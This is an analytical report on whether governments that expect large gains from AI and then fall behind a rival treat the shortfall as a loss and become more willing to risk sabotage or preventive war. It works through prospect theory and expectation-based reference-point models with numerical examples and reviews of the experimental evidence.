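# Expected AI gains as reference points: does falling behind feel like a loss, and does it make states gamble?

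## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Prospect theory describes how people choose when they cannot be sure of the outcome. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 as a rival to the standard economic model of rational choice. Its central idea is that people judge an outcome against a reference point, the outcome they treat as neutral. Anything better feels like a gain, anything worse feels like a loss, and people will often take a poor gamble to avoid a loss. Political scientists have used the theory since at least the early 1990s to explain why governments take risks. This report applies it to the wealth that governments expect from advanced AI.

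Suppose a country has a national income of 100, and AI makes it richer every year. Its government has come to count on an income of 200 within a decade, and has planned its pensions, armed forces and place in the world around that figure. Then a rival pulls ahead in AI and takes much of the business the government had expected to win, and the forecast drops to 150. Nobody in the country is poorer than before, and the decade will still be the best in its history, but its leaders see a loss of 50 to a rival. The claim is that they will now act like people facing a loss, and so become more willing to gamble on sabotage, coercion or war.

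### Five links

That claim is a chain, and each link has to hold for the next one to matter:

1. The state forms an expectation. Its leaders come to count on some share of the wealth from AI.
2. The expectation becomes the reference point. The leaders stop comparing the future with what the country has now and start comparing it with what they expected.
3. A rival's lead creates a shortfall, which is the gap between the outcome the leaders expected and the one they now foresee.
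4. The shortfall raises the leaders' willingness to take risks.
5. The risk open to them is preventive action.

"The state" is shorthand for the people who govern it, and whether a theory of individual choice fits a government at all is a separate problem. Preventive action means sabotaging, coercing or attacking a rival to stop it from becoming stronger. A preemptive attack, by contrast, responds to an attack that looks imminent. Preventive action against a rival's AI programme could include cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either would be easy, because cyberattacks might fail and the two countries leading AI development both have nuclear weapons. They also note that states have gone to war when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and they think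 a government might risk nuclear war again if it could see the other side's AI rapidly improving itself.

The last link shouldn't be taken for granted, because leaders who want to gamble can do so without attacking anyone. They could pour money into their own AI programme or cut corners on safety to catch up. So a shortfall could make leaders more reckless without making war more likely.

### How prospect theory works

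In the standard model, a person assigns a value to each possible level of final wealth, multiplies it by the probability of that level and adds up the results. In Kahneman and Tversky's theory, people instead assign values to gains and losses, and they multiply these values by decision weights that differ systematically from the stated probabilities.

A workplace bonus shows what difference the first change makes. Suppose an employer offers a worker either $100 for certain or the toss of a coin for $200 or nothing. Now suppose that the employer hands over $200 first, and then says that the worker must either give back $100 or toss a coin to decide between giving back all of it and giving back none. The final outcomes are the same in both cases: $100 for certain, or an even chance of $200 or nothing. The standard model therefore has no room for different answers. But people do tend to answer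 differently, and the size of the effect is on record. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked participants to choose between gambles and sure sums. An even chance of winning $200 was worth $76 to the median participant, so a sure $100 beats it. An even chance of losing $200 was only as bad as a sure loss of $89, so the coin beats handing back $100. (The participants judged bare gambles, with no employer and no envelope. The bonus is only a way of putting the two results side by side.)

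From choices like these Tversky and Kahneman estimated a value function, which turns a gain or loss of size x into a felt value v:

- for a gain, v(x) = x^0.88
- for a loss, v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88

The figure 2.25 measures loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. A gain of 100 is valued at about +58 and a loss of 100 at about −129. In the same experiment, the median participant would risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if they could win about $202. Loss aversion by itself makes people cautious, so they turn down bets that would make money on average.

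The exponent of 0.88 represents diminishing sensitivity: each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. A loss of 200 hurts about 1.84 times as much as a loss of 100, not twice as much. This makes gambling attractive to someone who is already losing, because the second hundred hurts less than the first and so seems worth risking for a chance to lose nothing. The loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both the sure loss and the gamble and cancels out. Desperate gambles are therefore usually better explained by diminishing sensitivity than by loss aversion.

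Probability weighting is the second of the two changes. People overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. The median participant found a 10% chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $23. That is more than the average loss of $20, so the participant would pay a little extra to avoid the risk. A 90% chance of losing $200 was only as bad as a sure loss of $155. That is well under the average loss of $180, so the participant would rather take the risk than accept a sure loss of $180. So a loss has to look likely before it tempts people to gamble. If leaders resemble these participants, those who see a small chance of falling behind should want to insure against it.

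The numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions, received a flat $25 and made choices over sums of no more than $400. For gambles with a probability of one half or more, all 25 were mostly cautious about gains and mostly willing to gamble over losses, and 22 of them also showed the full pattern at small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman also cite a study that found the pattern among experienced oil executives, though the large sums in it were hypothetical. These results are decent evidence for the shape of the curve, but they are not evidence that 2.25 is the right figure for a head of government thinking about a rival's data centres.

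With that caution, we can apply the formula to the imaginary country. Doing nothing leads to an income of 150. Suppose that sabotaging the rival leads to 200 if it works, and to 100 if it fails and the rival retaliates. Leaders who measure from today's 100 see a choice between a sure gain of 50 and a chance of gaining 100. Leaders who measure from the 200 they expected see a choice between a sure loss of 50 and a chance of losing 100. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply that a sure gain of $100 is as attractive as a 71% chance of winning $200, and that a sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200. The same percentages apply here because the power function gives the same answer at every scale. Leaders who measure from today would therefore want sabotage to have at least a 71% chance of success. Leaders who measure from their expectation would accept up to a 64% chance of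 failure, so they would settle for a 36% chance of success, even though their options and prospects are the same.

The claim therefore depends on where the reference point sits, and the 1992 theory is of limited help in locating it. Tversky and Kahneman divide a choice into framing, in which a person works out what the options are and what counts as neutral, and valuation, in which the person scores them. Their formulas cover only valuation, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that no formal theory of framing exists. The worker in the example had the $200 in hand before the employer asked for it back, whereas the imaginary government had only a forecast of its 200. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin later built a model in which recent expectations set the reference point, and the claim about AI needs something like it to be true of governments.

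### The hopeful view

AI abundance is the very large growth in wealth that some people expect advanced AI to bring. In support of this expectation, Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who think AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if developers keep scaling up without an agreement to slow down. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Others are doubtful because even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they make anyone richer.

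Abundance from AI might make peace more likely, because if the world's total wealth grows enough, a state can end up far richer than it has ever been even if its share shrinks. Suppose a state holds 20 out of a world total of 100. If AI multiplies the total by ten and the state's share falls by half, the state has 100, five times what it started with. Going to war for a larger share would put all of that at risk. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI and cooperation, has made proposals along these lines. Before turning to the dangers, Rendall and colleagues set out the general case that growth could ease tensions and encourage liberalization, and that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. They add that AI might help states monitor arms control agreements and make binding promises.

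This argument measures every outcome from the present. An income of 100 is a large gain from a reference point of 20. But leaders who had counted on keeping their old share were expecting 200, so to them the same 100 is a loss of half. The larger the promised total, the more a given drop in share takes away from what they expected. Abundance would then cause grievance, at least among the states that came second.

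### A claim without a single source

A search in October 2026 found no work that argues for or tests the whole chain for AI. Its parts come from separate literatures. The psychology comes from experiments on individuals, and the step to governments comes from political science. Levy's (2003) *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science* surveys what the theory implies for international relations and ends with the conceptual and methodological problems of applying it to politics. The last link comes from recent work on AI and preventive war, almost all of which relies on a different motive.

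Fear is the motive usually given for going to war over AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that states are rational actors who put survival first, and that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Those two assumptions are enough to imply a heightened risk of war between great powers, without any reference point. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, likewise ask whether states might fight to secure the advantages of AI for themselves or to deny them to rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) bases its remedy on the same diagnosis, arguing that greater confidence that the United States would not trample them might be enough to keep adversaries from starting a preventive war.

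Other work explains risk-taking by the payoffs. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state that is behind may choose to race even while the leader holds back, if it sees a small window to overtake and the harm from losing control of the AI is low enough. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the Cold War as a precedent for governments risking extinction rather than accepting defeat, and it too attributes this behaviour to competitive pressure and the fear of strategic disadvantage.

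The closest thing to direct observation is a set of war games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about AI competition, frequently saw states that were behind start a conflict near the end of the game. Real people took large risks from a losing position, as the chain predicts. But the facilitators think the players wanted to prevent a rival from locking in its hegemony and values, and nobody varied what the players expected at the outset, so the games fit the fear account at least as well.

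Fear and shortfall will often push a state the same way, since the rival that takes the wealth is usually the one that gains the power. Their effects can be told apart in two kinds of case. In the first, a state's survival is clearly safe, for example because it has a secure nuclear deterrent, but it gets much less from AI than it had counted on. Fear gives its leaders little reason to attack, but the shortfall still gives them one. In the second, two states are equally far behind the leader, but only one had ever expected to be in front. If the chain of ideas is right, that state should take greater risks.

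## How an expectation becomes a reference point

The imaginary government had an income of 100 and a forecast of 200, and its willingness to sabotage depended on which figure its leaders used as their reference point. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) proposed that a person's reference point is what she recently expected to happen. In their example, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 will see it as a loss, even if the job makes her richer than she was. Similarly, they argue that someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never thought of going, although neither has lost anything she owned. Expected AI wealth is like the concert, since no state owns it yet.

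### The model

For a single good such as income, the model comes down to one line:

u(w|r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

Here w is the outcome and r is the reference point. Consumption utility, m(w), is the ordinary benefit of what the income buys. The function μ turns the difference between the benefit received and the benefit expected into a feeling of gain or loss. In the simplest version, a gain of x adds ηx and a loss of x subtracts ηλx, where η (eta) sets how much gains and losses matter relative to consumption and λ (lambda) is the coefficient of loss aversion.

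This example uses m(w) = w, η = 1 and λ = 2, which are illustrative round numbers, not estimates. An employee who gets 50 after expecting 60 has a utility of 50 − 2 × 10 = 30. Her utility would be 50 if she had expected 50, and 60 if she had expected 40. The imaginary country, which gets 150 after expecting 200, has a utility of 150 − 2 × 50 = 50. A country that expected to stay at 100, and did, has a utility of 100. On these numbers, the leaders of the richer country are less satisfied.

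Unlike prospect theory, the model includes absolute wealth in the sum, and it applies μ to the benefits of income rather than to income itself. This could matter a great deal if AI makes countries very rich. If the last 50 would have bought little of value, missing it should hurt little, however firmly the leaders had expected it.

Few governments expect a single figure. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore let the reference point be a whole probability distribution. A person compares what she gets with everything she thought she might get, and weights each comparison by the probability she had given it. If she expected an even chance of $0 or $100, then $50 feels like a gain beside the $0 and a loss beside the $100, and her reaction mixes the two. The same income of 150 can therefore feel very different to different leaders:

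| What the leaders expected | Felt value of getting 150 |
|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 200 |
| An even chance of 100 or 200 | 125 |
| A 90% chance of 200, otherwise 100 | 65 |
| 200 for certain | 50 |

Leaders who always thought the race was open lose much less than leaders who never doubted they would win it.

Kőszegi and Rabin also had to explain where expectations come from, and they assumed that people are fully rational. A person correctly predicts both her circumstances and her own behaviour, so she can't expect to do something that she would refuse to do when the time came. They call a plan that she would actually carry out a personal equilibrium. Suppose a shopper values a pair of shoes at $60, with η and λ as before. If she expected to go home without them, she will buy only below $40, because the money feels like a loss and the shoes only like a gain. If she expected to buy them,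 she will pay up to $90, because going without now feels like a loss. At any price between $40 and $90, she would keep to either plan. Sarver's lecture slides, *Expectations-Based Reference Points* (2024), describe personal equilibrium as a constraint on the plans a person can make. Within that constraint, Kőszegi and Rabin suppose that she picks the plan she likes best, which here means buying whenever the price is below $60, just as she would without loss aversion. In their model, loss aversion changes a careful planner's choices only when she is uncertain what she will face.

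The assumption of rational expectations fits poorly with the claim about AI. Leaders with rational expectations would have given the rival's success its proper probability, so their reference point would already include the chance of ending up with 150. The worst disappointments in the table belong to overconfident leaders. The model may still apply to them, since Kőszegi and Rabin say it could work with any theory of how people form expectations. But researchers would have to find out what a particular state's leaders expected, because they couldn't deduce it from the odds those leaders faced.

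### Experiments with mugs and pens

Testing this idea requires people who own the same things and differ only in what they expect. In 2011, Ericson and Fuster gave every participant a mug and a chance of later being allowed to swap it for a pen. The chance was 10% for some and 90% for others. Those who were nearly sure of keeping the mug should have come to see it as theirs, and so been less willing to trade it. Ericson and Fuster's 2013 review of this literature, *The Endowment Effect*, reports that 23% of those with a 10% chance chose to trade, against 57% of those with a 90% chance.

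That is a large difference, but it comes from only 45 people. *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?* (Heffetz, 2018) reports the opposite result from an earlier version with 63 people, where 62% of those with the low chance wanted to trade, against 29% of those with the high chance. In that version Ericson and Fuster hadn't shown participants that their odds were random, so some may have read a low chance of swapping as a hint that the mug was the worse item. This explanation is sensible, but an effect that can reverse when a detail of the instructions changes is a weak basis for a theory of governments.

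Ericson and Fuster also asked 112 people what price they would accept for a mug. Those with an 80% chance of getting one free wanted about 20% more than those with a 10% chance. Camerer and co-authors later repeated the experiment with 262 people and, according to Heffetz, found an effect about 69% as large, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Heffetz and List independently ran the exchange experiment with a sample that grew to 560 people over several rounds, using a coin toss to decide whether each person received the mug or the pen. People tended to keep whichever item they were given, but those with strong expectations of keeping it were no more likely to do so, and if anything slightly less likely. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a gap as large as the 34 points in Ericson and Fuster's experiment. In their early working paper, *Is the Endowment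 Effect a Reference Effect?*, Heffetz and List removed ownership from the design and found no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce any of people's usual attachment to what they own. By Heffetz's account, Goette, Harms and Sprenger found tentative support for the model, but small changes in design altered their results.

### Experiments with effort

In the other main test, *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Falk and colleagues, 2009), people could do a tedious counting task for as long as they liked. Each participant had an even chance of receiving either their piece-rate earnings or a fixed fee. The fee was €3 for some and €7 for others, according to *Abeler et al. (2011) on Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2015), a summary of the published version. The fee doesn't change the pay for an extra task, so under the standard model its size shouldn't affect how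 long people work. But people with the higher fee worked longer and earned more, as they would if they disliked ending up with less than they might have had.

The follow-ups were less encouraging here too. Heffetz describes a replication with a much larger sample as only weakly successful. The model requires effort to rise steadily with expectations, but Gneezy, Goette and colleagues varied expectations further in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence* and found that it didn't.

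Even clear results from these experiments would show only that people treat an expectation as a reference point, not what a disappointed government would do. The participants who expected more worked harder, but they could not harm a rival or take a gamble, so the nearest equivalent for a state is spending more on its own AI programme.

In the newest work, *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for the conflicting results. Earlier tests assumed that everyone is loss averse, but some people are gain-seeking, meaning they weigh a gain more heavily than a loss of the same size. In the model, higher expectations should push gain-seeking people in the opposite direction from loss-averse people, so an average over everyone can hide both reactions. The researchers therefore measured each person's attitude to gains and losses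 before manipulating expectations, in two experiments with 1,524 participants in total.

In the effort experiment, 500 people chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of being paid 20 cents a row. Otherwise they got either $20 or nothing, however much they did. The chance of getting the $20 was 45% in one condition and 5% in the other. People chose to do about 26% more work when the chance of $20 was higher. Models with a fixed reference point, such as the present, predict no difference. The effect tended to be larger for people who had seemed more loss averse in the first stage, though the correlation was only 0.18.

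Around a quarter of the participants were gain-seeking. In one experiment they reacted in the opposite direction from the others, as the model implies. In the other they reacted in the same direction, but less strongly. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that the evidence for expectations as reference points is strong after allowing for these differences between people, but that something else also affects behaviour. They cite a study by Chapman and co-authors that found up to 59% gain-seeking behaviour in the general population, far more than among students. A given leader may therefore not be loss averse, and a gain-seeking one might not be troubled by a shortfall.

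Only a fairly modest part of the model has survived testing. Changing what people expect can change what they do, even when they own the same things, and the effect is larger among loss-averse people. The stronger predictions have done worse, because behaviour doesn't reliably shift in step with expectations, and expectations alone don't determine the reference point.

### Rival reference points

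If expectations only partly set the reference point, the oldest candidate for the other influence is the status quo, meaning what a person has now. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that the classic evidence for the status quo is weaker than it seems, because nearly all of it comes from situations in which people expected to keep what they had, where both accounts predict the same behavior. The predictions differ when people expect change, as governments do when they plan for AI.

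People may also measure outcomes against a goal they set themselves or against what someone else got. Ericson and Fuster give the example of an employee with a year-end bonus of $9,800. It is more than she expected or got last year, but less than her colleague's bonus and the round figure of $10,000, so she has mixed feelings. Suppose the imaginary country went from 100 to 150 while its rival went from 100 to 250, and the country's government had publicly set a target of 160.

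| Reference point | Figure | How an income of 150 looks |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 100 | A gain of 50 |
| Expectation | 200 | A loss of 50 |
| Public goal | 160 | A loss of 10 |
| Rival's income | 250 | A loss of 100 |

This gain is a loss when measured from three of the four reference points, so even if the leaders felt cheated, that wouldn't show that their expectations were the cause. A better test would compare them with the leaders of a second country that also went from 100 to 150 but had always expected to. The second country's leaders should be content if expectations set the reference point, but both countries' leaders should feel the same loss of 100 if the comparison with the rival sets it. One could also look for a country that fell short of its forecast for purely domestic reasons, such as a failure to build enough power stations. Its leaders would face the full shortfall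 but would have no foreign country to sabotage over it.

People probably use several reference points at once. Ericson and Fuster write the model with a separate weight for each, and think the evidence may require this. If the imaginary leaders weighted the present and their forecast equally, an outcome of 150 would feel like 125 on the earlier numbers, compared with 50 if only the forecast counted. A mixture therefore reduces the felt loss without removing it. Unfortunately, it also makes the theory easier to fit to any outcome, since an analyst who can choose the weights afterwards can explain either war or peace.

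### Adaptation

Reference points also move after a gain or a loss, as people come to treat the new situation as normal. How quickly this happens determines how long a shortfall could remain dangerous.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, made the simplest assumption, that a person feels the news when it arrives and has fully absorbed it by the next period. They acknowledge that this leaves out gradual adjustment. Until people adapt, their old expectations still govern their choices. This lag could explain why people are more willing to spend or risk surprise money than money they expected, which is called the house-money effect. Thierry Post and co-authors documented a version of it in a 2008 study of the game show *Deal or No Deal*. If leaders behave like this, a state that unexpectedly pulls ahead may also be reckless for a while, and a rise in risk-taking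 during an AI race wouldn't by itself be evidence of the loser's disappointment.

In the laboratory, reference points may adapt within minutes. Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, used a lottery to shift people's expectations and found no effect on how much they valued an item. Ericson and Fuster suggest this is because he asked for the valuations after people had learned the lottery result, by which time their reference points might have moved. That could be right, but the result would be the same if expectations had never affected the valuations.

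A government might adapt to upgrades and downgrades in its forecast at different speeds. Suppose it absorbs an upgrade within months but takes years to accept a downgrade. If its forecast rose from 150 to 200 and then fell back to 150, it would feel aggrieved for years over money it had briefly expected and never had. If it accepted the downgrade as quickly as the upgrade, the grievance would fade within months.

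Kőszegi and Rabin also note that people may give too much weight to losses because they underestimate how quickly they will get used to them. Leaders who make this mistake could start a dangerous confrontation to avoid a disappointment they would have got over.

### How long, and how firmly

In Kőszegi and Rabin's 2006 model, the reference point comes from the beliefs a person held between first focusing on a decision and shortly before the outcome. They give the example of someone who has long expected $100 and learns five minutes beforehand that she won't get it. When the five minutes are up, she still feels the missing money as a loss, even though she already knew it wasn't coming. Heffetz noticed that this is hard to reconcile with the experiments, which often give participants about five minutes to acquire a new reference point. He suggests that an expectation has to sink in, and that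 time matters mainly because it usually helps this happen. A new expectation about a mug might sink in within a few minutes, but one about something large that a person has long counted on might take much longer.

To test this, he had people roll a die 18 times and colour in a square for each result, so that some of them would get a feel for the odds they faced. Behaviour then moved closer to the model in two exchange experiments with 480 people, but not in two effort experiments with 127 and 120 people, so the idea remains promising but unproven. If it is right, a figure in a consultant's report on AI and growth won't become a government's reference point just because ministers have read and believe it. They would have to have lived with it, for example by building budgets around it.

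Reference points also depend on when people start thinking about a decision. In *Framing, Expectations and Reference Points*, März (2016) found that changing how he presented a decision changed when people first focused on it, and with that their reference point. A government that first thought seriously about AI income after its rival was already ahead would never have held the higher expectation. On this account, it would have less reason to feel aggrieved than one that started planning early.

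A more awkward problem is that distant losses may be felt only faintly. In their 2009 paper, Kőszegi and Rabin allow news about the near future to hurt more than news about the distant future. They conjecture that the pain falls steeply with distance at first and then levels off, so that bad news about 117 days from now feels much like bad news about 116 days from now, though they admit there is little evidence either way. Preventive action has to come early, when most of the lost wealth is still many years away, so the shortfall may not hurt much until it is too late to prevent.

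Ericson and Fuster describe a field experiment that Hossain and List ran in a factory. Some workers received a provisional bonus that they would lose if they missed a production threshold, and others could earn the same bonus by reaching that threshold. The workers who stood to lose the bonus were more productive, though this result was more robust for group bonuses than for individual ones. Both sets of workers faced the same payments, so expectations alone don't easily explain the difference. Holding something, even provisionally, seems to set a firmer reference point than being promised it. By analogy, a state should react more strongly to losing AI revenue that it already collects than to losing revenue that it has only forecast.

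Online auctions come closer to a race, because the leader can watch its lead slip. Heyman, Orhun and Ariely argue, according to Ericson and Fuster, that people who have held the winning bid for longer are more likely to go above their original limit to keep it. *Expectation, Disappointment, and Exit* (Backus, Blake and Masterov, 2017) found that each extra day in the lead made bidders who lost abruptly 6 percentage points more likely to leave the marketplace altogether. So attached bidders seem to overpay while they can still win, and give up once they can't. If states behave similarly, the dangerous period would be while a lead is slipping but not yet gone. The paper found no such effect of time in the lead among losers who had already seen higher competing bids, which suggests that a government that had watched its rival catch up month by month would take being overtaken more calmly than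 one surprised by a sudden breakthrough.

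## When falling short makes a gamble attractive, and when it does not

A government that has fallen behind in AI can accept less than it expected, or it can take a risk to try to make up the difference. Suppose a state holds 20 units of wealth and had expected AI to raise this to 50, but a rival has pulled ahead and the state is now on course for 30. Its leaders could try to cripple the rival's AI programme. If the attempt works, the state gets its 50. If it fails, the rival retaliates and the state ends up with 10. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the gamble yields 30 on average, the same as doing nothing. Leaders who cared only about the average would have no preference.

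### One gamble, two reference points

Leaders who measure from the 50 they expected see a sure loss of 20 if they do nothing, and an even chance of losing 40 or nothing if they gamble. Tversky and Kahneman's value function gives:

- do nothing: −2.25 × 20^0.88 = −31.4
- gamble: ½ × 0 + ½ × (−2.25 × 40^0.88) = −28.9

The gamble hurts less, so they take it. Leaders who measure from the 20 they already hold see a sure gain of 10, or an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 10:

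- do nothing: 10^0.88 = 7.6
- gamble: ½ × 30^0.88 + ½ × (−2.25 × 10^0.88) = 1.4

They refuse by a wide margin. Probability weighting doesn't change either group's choice. Tversky and Kahneman estimate that people give an even chance of a loss a weight of about 0.45 and an even chance of a gain a weight of about 0.42. With those weights, the gamble is worth −26.2 to the first group of leaders and 0.6 to the second.

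Most real leaders would probably fall between the two. If they gave equal weight to both reference points, they would refuse the gamble, because they would value it at −13.7 and the alternative at −11.9. If they had a single reference point that was slipping from 50 towards 30, they would stop wanting the gamble once that point fell below about 43, or about 40 with probability weighting. So leaders would only have to get over a third to a half of their disappointment before the gamble stopped tempting them.

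### Why the leaders gamble

As with the imaginary country, the disappointed leaders' taste for risk comes from diminishing sensitivity, not loss aversion. If we make the value curve straight but keep the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25, both options are worth −45 to them, so they are indifferent. If we keep the curve but weight losses and gains equally, doing nothing is worth −14.0 and the gamble −12.8, so they still gamble.

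Loss aversion matters more for the contented leaders, who measure from 20, because one of their outcomes is a gain and the other a loss. Without probability weighting, they would want a 67% chance of success before acting, but only 55% if they were not loss-averse. The disappointed leaders would act at 46% with or without loss aversion. Much of the difference between the two groups therefore comes from loss aversion, which makes the contented leaders more cautious but no longer restrains the disappointed ones.

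The size of the prize matters too. For the disappointed leaders, a gamble that yields 40 or 20 is only slightly better than doing nothing (−31.0 against −31.4), because even winning would leave them with less than they expected. A gamble that yields 60 or 0 is about as good as doing nothing, because the extra 10 counts only as a gain, while the extra loss still counts more than double. The most tempting gamble is one that would win back almost exactly what they expected. Thaler and Johnson predicted this in 1990 for people who have lost money, and called it the break-even effect.

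This gives another way to tell disappointment from fear. A state that feared for its survival would want the largest possible lead over its rival, perhaps even a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate every other state. A state that was only disappointed should aim to recover its expected share and then stop.

### What a small cost does

The gamble so far has had no cost, but every act of sabotage does. The attacker uses up secret access that it can't use again, and may face sanctions or lose trade even if the operation succeeds. If the cost is the same whether or not the operation works, about 1.5 units (7% of the shortfall of 20) is enough to make the disappointed leaders do nothing. With probability weighting, it takes about 3 units (16%).

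The margin is this thin because the estimated curve is nearly straight. If the exponent were 0.95 instead of 0.88, a cost of about 0.65 would be enough.

A better chance of success could make up for a higher cost. The table gives the chance each set of leaders would need before acting, with probability weighting included.

| Cost of acting | Leaders who expected 50 | Leaders who go by the average | Leaders who measure from 20 |
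|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 41% | 52.5% | 82% |
| 5 | 58% | 62.5% | 89% |
| 10 | 78% | 75% | 95% |

When acting costs little, the disappointed leaders accept odds that would lose them wealth on average. When it costs 10, they require better odds than leaders who maximize expected wealth, because failure would leave them with nothing and they overweight the fairly small chance of it. They are still more willing to act than leaders whose reference point is 20.

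A shortfall could therefore tip a state towards deniable action that does it little harm far more easily than towards a major war. A cyberattack on a data centre might do the attacker very little harm if the victim can't prove who did it. War between nuclear powers would do far more harm than 16% of any plausible shortfall, so on these numbers disappointment alone wouldn't come close to justifying it. But leaders may misjudge the harm they risk. If they expect a covert operation to do them 1 unit of harm and it sets off a confrontation that does them 10, the shortfall has helped to cause a conflict they would have avoided had they foreseen the harm. How much the rival might concede to prevent this is a separate question that depends on both sides' expectations.

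### Surprise, planning and insurance

The disappointed leaders gamble because their reference point is still at 50 when they have to choose. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) applied their model of expectations to choices like this in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, and found that people's attitude to a risk should depend on whether they expected it.

They use an example about insurance. A person faces an even chance of having to pay $100, and can insure against it for $55. The insurance is slightly overpriced, since the average loss is $50. Whether she buys it depends on what she had expected:

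- If she had expected to keep all her money, the bill is a surprise. Paying $55 is a sure loss, while refusing gives her an even chance of losing nothing, so diminishing sensitivity pushes her to gamble, just like the disappointed leaders.
- If she had expected to pay $55 for insurance, paying it doesn't feel like a loss at all. Refusing would now expose her to an even chance of losing another $45 or gaining $55. Losses count about double, so she buys the insurance.
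- If she had expected to face the risk uninsured, she has already come to terms with both outcomes. Losing the $100 partly wipes out a gain she was only hoping for, and losing nothing partly spares her a loss she had feared. The gamble bothers her less, so she is less willing to pay to get rid of it.

With the values used earlier for their model (η = 1, λ = 2) and no diminishing sensitivity, she would pay up to $60 for insurance if she had expected to buy it, and only $50 in the other two cases. Diminishing sensitivity lowers the figure further for the surprised person. Tversky and Kahneman's median participant, who was asked without warning in a laboratory, considered an even chance of losing $100 only as bad as a sure loss of $42.

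Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that laboratory experiments will often understate how cautious people are about risks they expect, because most participants don't know what they are about to face. This is a problem for any argument that applies Tversky and Kahneman's estimates directly to governments, which have expected the AI race for years.

The evidence they cite is suggestive but limited. Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Joaquim Silvestre paid participants for a first session and warned them that they could lose money in a second one weeks later. In the second session, most participants were cautious about both likely and unlikely losses, whereas people in laboratory studies usually take risks to avoid likely losses. In Post and co-authors' study of *Deal or No Deal*, contestants who had just had bad news turned down better offers than others did, so an unexpected setback seems to have made them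 more willing to take risks. Jack Knetsch and J. A. Sinden found that people are less averse to a lottery they already own than to one they have to buy, which fits the idea that expecting a risk makes it easier to bear.

Investors and homeowners are often reluctant to sell for less than they paid, and Kőszegi and Rabin explain this in the same way. Investors who expected to make money will take risks to avoid an unexpected loss, but those who bought a very risky share knowing they had a good chance of losing are less inclined to. The model also implies that a homeowner in a booming market may refuse an offer above what she paid if it is below what she had counted on. She is in nearly the same position as the state that is on course for 30, holds 20 and refuses to settle for less than 50.

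### A sudden lead and a slow one

A sudden AI lead resembles the surprise bill because the government that fell behind would have to respond while it was still planning on getting 50. The weeks or months after its rival's breakthrough would therefore be the most dangerous.

If the rival's lead grows slowly, the government has time to adapt. If its leaders had come to expect 30, doing nothing would be worth 0 to them and the gamble −8.7, so they would readily refuse the gamble. They would also have time to arrange something like insurance, for example by agreeing to limits on their own programme in exchange for a guaranteed share of the rival's gains. Leaders who had planned to make those concessions wouldn't experience them as a loss.

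Kőszegi and Rabin find that people should be most cautious when they can commit to a choice well before the outcome. In their worked example, a person worth about $1 million faces an even chance of winning or losing $100. She would pay $9 to avoid the gamble if it came as a surprise and she had expected no change, $48 if she had anticipated the choice, and $71 if she could commit far in advance. By this logic, an agreement about AI would be easier to reach years before anyone knew who was winning.

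Slowness doesn't always produce caution, though. A government might spend those years thinking the race was wide open, with a real chance of ending up anywhere between 10 and 50. It would then resemble the person who expected to face the risk uninsured. In the same worked example, adding an unavoidable risk of up to $1,000 either way cuts the $48 to 56 cents. Leaders who had lived with great uncertainty about AI might hardly notice the added risk of a covert operation. They wouldn't seek out risk for its own sake, but they would be much less cautious than leaders with a settled forecast.

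Governments also face many other risks at once, such as recessions, elections and epidemics. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that if people considered all their risks together, the reference point would have almost no effect on how they treated any small one. Their results depend on people considering each decision in isolation, and they say that little is known about how far people do this. Ministers seem more likely to do it in a crisis meeting about a rival's data centres than in an annual budget, where they trade AI off against everything else.

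### When the stakes are very large

The model so far concerns modest sums. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that for very large ones the reference point should matter little because of diminishing sensitivity, which is also what makes the disappointed leaders gamble. If most of the possible outcomes are far from the reference point, moving it a little hardly changes how any of them feels. People then care mainly about the ordinary benefit of being richer. Since each extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, they are cautious whatever they expected.

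They illustrate this with three even gambles faced by the same person with $1 million. The table shows how much she would pay to avoid each one. A negative figure means someone would have to pay her to give up the gamble.

| What she had expected | Win or lose $100 | Win or lose $10,000 | Win or lose $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | −$33 | −$712 | $128,429 |
| No change | $9 | $432 | $132,246 |
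| To face this choice, and planned for it | $48 | $757 | $138,502 |

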